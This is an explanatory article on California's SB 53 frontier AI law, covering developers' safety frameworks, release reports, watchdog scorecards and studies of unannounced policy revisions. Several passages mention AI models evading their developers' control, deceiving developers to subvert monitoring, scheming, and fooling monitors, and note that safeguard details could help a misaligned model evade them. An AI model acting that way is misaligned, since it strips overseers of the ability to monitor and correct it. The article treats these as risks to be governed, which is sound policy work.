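# Watchdog assessments and complaints about compliance with California's SB 53

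## What SB 53 requires and what outsiders can check

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest AI developers must now publish a document on how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, follow it, and report publicly on each new model they release. Nonprofits and researchers have checked up on the companies by scoring these documents, tracking changes in them and comparing them with the models that reach the market. One nonprofit, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of breaking the law, which OpenAI denies.

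How much such a check can prove depends on what the law requires developers to do and how much of that the public can see. The law is deliberately modest. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 supplied the principles for SB 53. That September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), called the new approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed one, relying on transparency to keep developers accountable.

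### Which companies and which risks

Computing power and revenue determine who has to comply. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

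Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company is above or below these thresholds, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish either figure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

The law concerns only catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

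- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Even at that scale, the definition excludes risks from information available in much the same form outside a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. A model that defrauded thousands of people in separate small incidents would not qualify either, whatever the total, because the threshold applies to each incident separately.

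### The framework

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which it sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects, and the developer has to describe its approach to each:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
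3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before deciding to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to owe new disclosures;
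7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that it carries these processes out;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The list sets the ten subjects a framework must discuss but leaves the content to the developer. For example, the fifth subject requires a company to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but no provision requires it to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom has since signed two separate bills on audits, neither of which changes the ten subjects. One sets up a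 framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other creates a state registry of auditors, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Once the framework exists, the developer must implement and comply with it. Under SB 53, departing from the framework is itself a ground for a civil penalty, whereas before 2026 a company that departed from its published safety policy risked embarrassment.

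The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The California Legislature did not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. On a plain reading, a company may change its framework, release a model under the new terms, and publish those terms some weeks later, so an outsider who checks the release against the published framework that day may be using an outdated version.

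### The release report

The second public document arrives with each model. Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, a developer must publish what the statute calls a transparency report, here called a release report. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
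- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

This information is close to a product label. Large frontier developers must also include safety information. They must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for that model. A developer may put all this in a larger document. This is usually a system card, the safety document that developers already published with their models before the law existed.

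The duty to publish a report has two triggers, deployment and substantial modification. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months, and let outside testers examine it, without having to publish a report. The act does not define substantial modification. Each developer sets its own criterion and explains it under the sixth framework subject, so a critic who thinks an upgraded model needed a new report has to start from that criterion.

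### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. As worded, the ban would cover statements outside the required documents, such as a blog post or a comment to a journalist.

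An exception protects a statement that the developer made in good faith, but only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. The exception applies to statements, not to the separate duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape liability for claiming to comply, but still be liable for failing to comply. An outside critic would normally need internal evidence to show that a developer knew a statement was unreasonable, but may be able to see a broken commitment in the published record.

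Developers may redact parts of what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something was removed, but they can't check whether the removal was justified.

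A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, on any of four grounds:

- it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document;
- it makes a prohibited statement;
- it fails to report an incident;
- it fails to comply with its own framework.

An earlier draft set the maximum penalty at $10 million. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but no matching fine. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reads this as leaving private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. A watchdog that believes it has found a violation can publish its findings and send them to the Attorney General, who decides whether to bring a case.

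### What stays confidential

Some of the most informative material goes only to the state. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and share with the office. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

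SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. Unauthorized access to model weights, theft of the weights, and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that requires no injury is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

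Developers file both kinds of document through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use it to report a critical safety incident, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports. The portal has no channel for complaints that a company has not followed its framework.

The act exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. An earlier draft would have made the internal-use assessments public. The public instead gets an annual report on incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form, beginning in 2027.

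SB 53 gives some employees a protected way to report concerns, which outsiders lack. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Their reports are also confidential.

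### Sorting the duties by what an outsider can see

The table arranges the main duties by how far someone with only public information can check them.

| Duty | Who owes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on ten subjects | Large frontier developers | Whether it exists and addresses each subject |
| Publish a release report on time | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Whether it appeared by the release date and contains the listed items |
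| Publish material modifications with a justification | Large frontier developers | The new text and the reasons, but seldom the date of the internal decision |
| Follow the framework | Large frontier developers | Only commitments that leave a public trace |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | The statement, but often not the facts behind it |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yearly anonymized totals from 2027 |
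| Send internal-use risk summaries to the state | Large frontier developers | Nothing |

An outsider can check that a document exists by visiting a website and noting the date. It is harder to check whether the document covers what the law requires. A reader can find the passage on third-party evaluators, for example, but has to judge whether two vague sentences count as a description of the company's approach. The statute gives little guidance on this, and the state has not settled it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

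Accusations of breach usually depend on whether a release matches the developer's framework. To check this, an outsider takes a commitment from the framework, establishes that the model met the condition that triggers it, and looks in the release report for evidence that the developer did what it promised. If the report does not mention a step, the developer may have taken it without reporting it, or may never have taken it. But a large frontier developer has to summarize the steps it took to fulfill the framework, so an omission can be a defect in the report even if the safeguard was in place. Outsiders mostly cannot check commitments about internal conduct, such as a review by a safety committee, because the public sees the company's statement that the review happened but has no minutes to check it against.

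### Developers write the rules they must follow

All of this measures a company against what the company itself has written. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Two hypothetical companies illustrate the consequences.

Suppose a developer called Alder promises in its framework that its safety team will test every new model for hacking ability and apply whatever safeguards the team considers appropriate. Another developer, Birch, promises that if a model scores above 60 percent on a named hacking test, it will not release the model until an outside firm has spent two weeks attacking the safeguards. Each company then builds a model that scores 65 percent, gives an outside firm five days with it, and releases it with an honest report. Birch has violated its framework and could owe up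 to $1 million, while Alder has kept its promise, even though the models are equally capable and the companies took the same precautions. Anyone can find Birch's violation by comparing its framework with its report, but Alder's promise is too vague to check this way.

A prudent lawyer at Birch would recommend promising less next time, and SB 53 allows it. Birch can replace the two-week rule with Alder's wording without official approval, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Even with its vague framework, Alder must address all ten subjects, may not claim precautions it does not take, and must keep the framework public so that customers, journalists and rating organizations can read it. But these requirements are modest, and a company may have a clean compliance record because it acts carefully or only because it worded its framework carefully.

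The law's design responds to a dilemma described by Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers, in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves society exposed. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law has them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence. The state can then learn from that evidence what to require later.

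Governor Newsom proposed going further in recommendations released on 18 November 2026, which Random Lengths News published in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all of them and require independent testing throughout a model's development and deployment. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Lawmakers could introduce legislation based on these proposals no earlier than 7 December.

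## How scorecards rate the frameworks and release reports

Several groups publish scorecards that rate AI companies' policies on catastrophic risk against a list of criteria, but the policy they rate is not always the one the company must legally follow. Many companies had published a policy before SB 53 existed, because they had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. To comply with the law, a company could present that policy as its frontier AI framework or write a new document. An outsider checking a developer against its framework therefore first has to know which document that is.

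### Which document counts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage or loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, would remain a voluntary policy setting out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

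OpenAI made a similar division. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its SB 53 framework, and kept its older Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's duty to comply applies only to its SB 53 framework, so the Attorney General probably could not penalize it merely for breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP. A misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be a violation.

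Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety policies. The table gives the dates for six of those developers.

| Developer | Main policy on catastrophic risk | Earliest version collected | Latest version collected | Separate compliance document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 8 July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025, latest version 24 July 2026) |
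| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 17 April 2026 | None in the collection |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, formerly Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 7 April 2026 | None in the collection |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 | None in the collection |
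| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, formerly Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | 30 June 2026 | None in the collection |

Zhu's inventory records titles and dates but not the legal role that each company gives a document, so Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may rely on the policy in the table or on something outside the collection. The timing of xAI's policy suggests a link to SB 53, because the company issued it under the new title on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. The title also resembles the statute's term, "frontier AI framework", but this is weak evidence because Meta was already using almost the same name in February 2025. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is a different document from OpenAI's, which has the same name.

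It is also uncertain which other companies must publish a framework. Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA both published safety policies in February 2025, but that does not show that either exceeds the law's thresholds. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, says the affiliates whose revenue counts toward the threshold could include major investors. If so, a developer with modest sales of its own might still have to comply.

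### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

The most detailed scorecard comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, which required 780 separate judgments. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

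- **risk identification**, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and how a model could lead to harm;
- **risk analysis and evaluation**, which covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results would trigger a response;
- **risk treatment**, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring;
- **risk governance**, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company discloses.

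For each criterion, a policy receives one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. It receives 0 percent if it does not mention the practice, 10 percent if it barely acknowledges it, 25 percent if it partly addresses it, and 50 percent if it gives decent information with important gaps. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of importance and gave the four dimensions equal weight in the overall score.

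Meta's score for risk modeling is an example of this process. Risk modeling means tracing the steps by which an AI model could cause harm. In its framework, Meta committed to developing "threat scenarios" for each catastrophic outcome it worries about and mapping how each outcome could come about. One such outcome was a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Meta described how an attack with a goal such as holding the company to ransom might unfold, and listed examples of the capabilities a model would need.

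The researchers gave Meta credit for this, but the company did not estimate how likely or how severe its scenarios were. Like every other company, it also scored 10 percent or less on committing to update its risk models with findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Meta scored 41 percent for risk modeling, the highest of the twelve companies. That figure is a weighted average of several criteria, so it is not one of the seven possible scores.

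Meta did much worse on looking for unknown risks, where every company scored between 0 and 10 percent. It scored 23 percent for risk identification as a whole, 27 for analysis, 20 for treatment and 15 for governance, which average to an overall score of 21 percent. A company can therefore have the best risk modeling in the group and still get a low total, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which promises are missing.

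Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues drew their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. The low scores partly reflect how young AI risk management is. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment any developer had already made on each criterion.

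The scores also depend on judgment. Cohere, for example, said its policy left out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems replicating themselves because it considered the research on these risks immature and often unclear about how the harm would occur. It scored no more than 10 percent for explaining its exclusions, though a more lenient grader could have given it more. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable evaluators may disagree, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

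The study did not score Anthropic's SB 53 framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in SB 53. It scored version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, which the researchers considered more comprehensive. Anthropic has since replaced that version. Zhu points out that a score for an outdated text measures a promise the developer no longer makes. SaferAI has continued to rate companies, most recently in July 2026.

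### Other scorecards and trackers

The broadest scorecard of 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey sent to each company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, using their own judgment rather than fixed weights for the 37 indicators.

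The institute showed the panel how SB 53's provisions relate to each domain, but only as background and not as a grading standard, so a grade reflects what the experts consider good practice. The same is true of the SaferAI scores. The table compares results for the five companies that appear in both scorecards.

| Developer | SaferAI, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment |
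|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

Both scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of this group and xAI at the bottom. The two ratings are less independent than they appear in the table, because the Future of Life Institute took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading.

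Scorecards differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its policy contained more explicit commitments on risk modeling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind often left itself discretion, for instance by writing that something "may be updated if deemed necessary". Scorecards that consider a company's wider conduct rate Google DeepMind higher. The gap is largest at AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which also counted safety research and other practices. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

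AI Lab Watch can't be used to check compliance with SB 53 because Stein-Perlman last updated it on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed the law. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether developers disclose certain kinds of information about their models. It began in October 2023, and its first two editions also predate the law.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares policies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve developers' policies have in common. METR also keeps an archive of past and present versions of the policies, *Published company policies*, with a notice that including a document does not endorse its substance. This archive may be more useful than a grade to someone investigating a possible violation, because it can show what a company was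 promising on the day it released a model.

### What reviewers say about the release reports

Release reports usually take the form of system cards, which some developers call model cards. The Future of Life Institute's experts used these documents to judge how companies had tested their flagship models, and their comments give some idea of how much the reports disclose. The institute did not review each report for legal completeness.

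**Anthropic** received credit for testing whether models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme against their developers or pursue their own goals. One reviewer complained that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". **Google DeepMind** used outside testers, but its model cards were less detailed than those of the other leaders, and a reviewer noted that it had no formal audit.

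**Meta** had carried out more internal and external evaluations than before, but the panel faulted it for leaving out tests of whether its models can manipulate people. **xAI** fared worst of the four. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of data on automated AI research and weak elicitation, meaning the testers did too little to bring out the model's full abilities.

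Some criticisms applied across the industry. No company had tested the flagship models under review in a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. When outsiders tested a model, the developer sometimes paid for the testing, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI did, or disclosed little about whether the testers were free to publish.

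These are substantial complaints about safety, but SB 53 does not require most of what the reviewers wanted.

| Criticism | What SB 53 requires in the release report |
|---|---|
| No independent review of the evaluations | A summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, which could be "not at all" |
| Payment of outside testers | Nothing about payment |
| No human uplift trials | A summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments carried out under the framework, whatever their method |
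| No tests of manipulation or automated AI research | The same summary; the law's definition of catastrophic risk names neither subject |

Any of these gaps could still become a legal problem if the company's own framework promised the missing step. In its comments on testing and frameworks, the panel does not check for such broken promises or accuse any of the four companies of breaking SB 53, so the comments are no basis for inferring a violation.

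xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 illustrates the kind of evidence that would support an accusation. The company released the model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. An outsider could establish both the commitment and the missing card from public sources. The launch could not have violated SB 53, which took effect almost six months later. If the company and the model met the law's thresholds, a similar launch today would raise a question under both the duty to publish a release report and the duty to follow the framework.

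### Models used only inside the company

Release reports contain little about how a developer uses a model before release, and the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to the state are confidential. Yet companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to write code and conduct AI research, sometimes before anyone outside has tested them. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, telling the Future of Life Institute that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

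Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that neither SB 53 nor the corresponding European code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should report. They propose a list of questions that could guide both public system cards and confidential reports to regulators. The questions cover models that do sensitive work within a company, such as conducting research, generating training data or maintaining infrastructure, even if customers can also use them.

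| Subject | Examples of what a developer could disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to public ones; its scores on tests relevant to AI research; its share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally |
| Usage | Which tasks the model performs; whether it works unsupervised for minutes, hours or days; what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
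| Safety measures | How the company monitors the model; whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors; how it scores on tests for misaligned behavior |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; roughly how many employees have access; how it would respond to concerning behavior |

These details would let outsiders assess risks that test scores alone do not reveal. For example, a model that writes code for an hour while an engineer checks every change poses a different risk from one that alters the training process for days without review. If the second model had hidden faults, it might pass them on to its successors or introduce unnoticed security flaws. A release report that described only the finished product would omit this history.

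Disclosure also has risks. A company that revealed how it divides its computing power could tell competitors something about its research strategy. Companies that learned a rival had shifted resources toward automated research might do the same faster. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them.

Charnock and colleagues would manage these risks by publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. A company could also delay publication, for instance until it had announced the model. To limit the burden of testing, they suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that some reputational risk would remain, because a regulator might still object to what it read.

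Developers already disclose some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic has said its Mythos model was widely used inside the company late in its development, and OpenAI has described how its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions. Outside access can also be useful. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

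The proposal is easier to adopt in confidential reports than in public ones. A common list of questions would let California's Office of Emergency Services compare the summaries it receives from different companies. In public reports, developers would have to adopt the proposal voluntarily, since SB 53 does not require them to disclose most of these facts.

### From a low score to a violation

A score of 18 percent does not necessarily mean that a company is failing to comply with SB 53. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, the lowest score SaferAI can give for a criterion, because their policies did not mention internal auditors in any relevant way. But SB 53 requires only a description of internal governance, and a company could meet that requirement by describing a safety committee instead.

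A zero would matter more if the criterion matched one of the ten subjects the law requires a framework to address. For instance, a developer whose framework contained nothing about responding to critical safety incidents would have omitted a required subject. An investigator would still need to confirm that the company was a large frontier developer and that the scorecard was based on the document the company names as its SB 53 framework.

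Scores of 10 or 25 percent are harder to interpret. They usually mean that the policy mentions a subject but says little about it, and the state has not settled how much detail is enough. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

One reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's panel wrote that xAI's framework lacked a defined decision-making authority and "any advisory, audit, or oversight body". This criticism comes close to a legal requirement, because internal governance is one of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to address. That makes it a better lead for an investigator than xAI's D grade. But the statute does not require an oversight body, and the investigator would have to read the framework to see whether it described some other arrangement. xAI has also published a new version since the panel received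 its evidence.

The panel objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. This may be a serious weakness in how the company makes decisions, but if a framework openly gives leaders this power, they would be following the framework by using it. A company can therefore lose marks for a rule that it has disclosed and is following.

Developers also have grounds for objecting to scorecards as a measure of legal compliance. In its statement on SB 53, Anthropic argued that transparency rules should be flexible and lightweight, and should not lock in technical methods that may soon make little sense. Anthropic was discussing legislation, but the argument also applies to scorecards, because a checklist of 65 practices rewards companies for committing to methods in advance, even though a better one might emerge before they build the model.

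This objection is strongest for technical details such as the choice of test. It is weaker for basic accountability, such as who may stop a release, because a company can settle that without predicting how AI will develop. In the SaferAI results, the gap between typical and best practice was also widest in governance, where a company that adopted the best existing practices would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

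Developers could also object that a policy does not show everything a company does. A firm may leave some precautions out of its public commitments, perhaps to avoid legal liability, and SaferAI would give it no credit for them. Stelling and colleagues accept this but reply that the documents exist so that outsiders can hold companies to account, which private precautions do not help them do. A company can also score well in the study by promising things that it never does.

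A good score doesn't prove compliance either. Birch, the hypothetical developer that promised two weeks of outside testing, would outscore the vaguer Alder on any of these scorecards, even though only Birch broke the law.

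## How changes to the frameworks are tracked

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the current text of its framework, so a company can end a legal obligation by deleting the sentence that created it. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer that promised two weeks of outside testing, dropped that promise in March. Someone who read only the new version would find nothing wrong with a five-day test in May. They would have to compare the two versions to notice that Birch had lowered its standard.

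California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework and a justification, but does not require it to list the changes, mark them in the text or keep the old version online. A company could replace a long document, explain in a paragraph that its understanding of the risks has improved, and leave readers to find the changes themselves.

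### The AI Policy Watchtower

The Midas Project runs a public monitor called the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. It also publishes analyses of cases where the Midas Project believes a company has broken its own policy. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the organization, sorts recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules.

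In one of these cases, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

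A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, the public used that model for seven days before Google published anything about its risks. The inference is plausible, but it rests on a test score and a release date, which can't prove which model Google was running.

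The Watchtower helps find individual cases like this, but it does not measure how often companies change their policies without saying so. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure that in September 2026.

### How "Silent Revision" counts changes

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety policies, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. The collection includes nine files that companies replaced without changing the version number. Most of those replacements only corrected typographical errors or links, but in March 2025 Meta used one to narrow the range of models its framework covered.

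Seven of the developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions of their frameworks. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". Zhu matched each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart, if any, in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

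A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is;
- what the company will disclose;
- what happens as a result of a test.

Rewording and renumbering do not count as changes. Removing an item from a list that begins with "including" does count, because the company had guaranteed to cover every item it named, but removing one from a list of examples does not.

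For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision alone. The account could be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked).

| Status | What a reader of the account would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta changed its response to a "high" risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and put this in its change log |
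| Partly announced | That something about this commitment, or its group, changed | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and made this at least every twelve; its change log mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation; none of its twelve changelog items mentioned this |

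The silent revision rate comes in two forms, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

**Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes**

**Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes**

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic updated the RSP, its voluntary safety policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1. It kept 56 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one, for five material changes. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five, so both rates are zero.

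Anthropic described the changes in two places besides the redline: its page for the policy and the policy's own changelog. On the page, Anthropic (2026) explained two clarifications, neither of which it thought significantly changed the substance, and mentioned "smaller edits for style and clarity". A reader relying on these two accounts could identify three of the five changes. For the fourth, Anthropic mentioned how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, the regular assessments of its models' dangers, but did not indicate which way this had changed. Neither account mentioned the fifth, which concerned the comparison that determines when a Risk Report must cover a model used only inside the company.

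The strict rate is therefore (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40 percent, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. Zhu traced this revision separately to test the method, so it is not one of the twelve pairs used for the main results.

### What the study found

Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four all belong to xAI, which published none. Across the eight, Zhu counted 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69. The lenient rate counts only the 118 and is 30 percent.

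The rate depends on what counts as a single change. Zhu's main figures count each altered commitment separately, so a section rewrite that a company announces in one line may count as ten changes. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

Longer explanations did little to help. Companies that described their revisions in prose had a strict rate of 70 percent, compared with 61 percent for those that itemized the changes, a gap that could be due to chance. The number of items mattered more than the number of words, though with only eight pairs this pattern is loose. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes and had a strict rate of 86 percent, while OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes and had a strict rate of 57 percent.

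Zhu also looked at whether the changes made the policies stronger or weaker. Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This figure makes the overall change look worse than it was because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to slightly less than half of all changes. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it made the commitment stronger in another respect.

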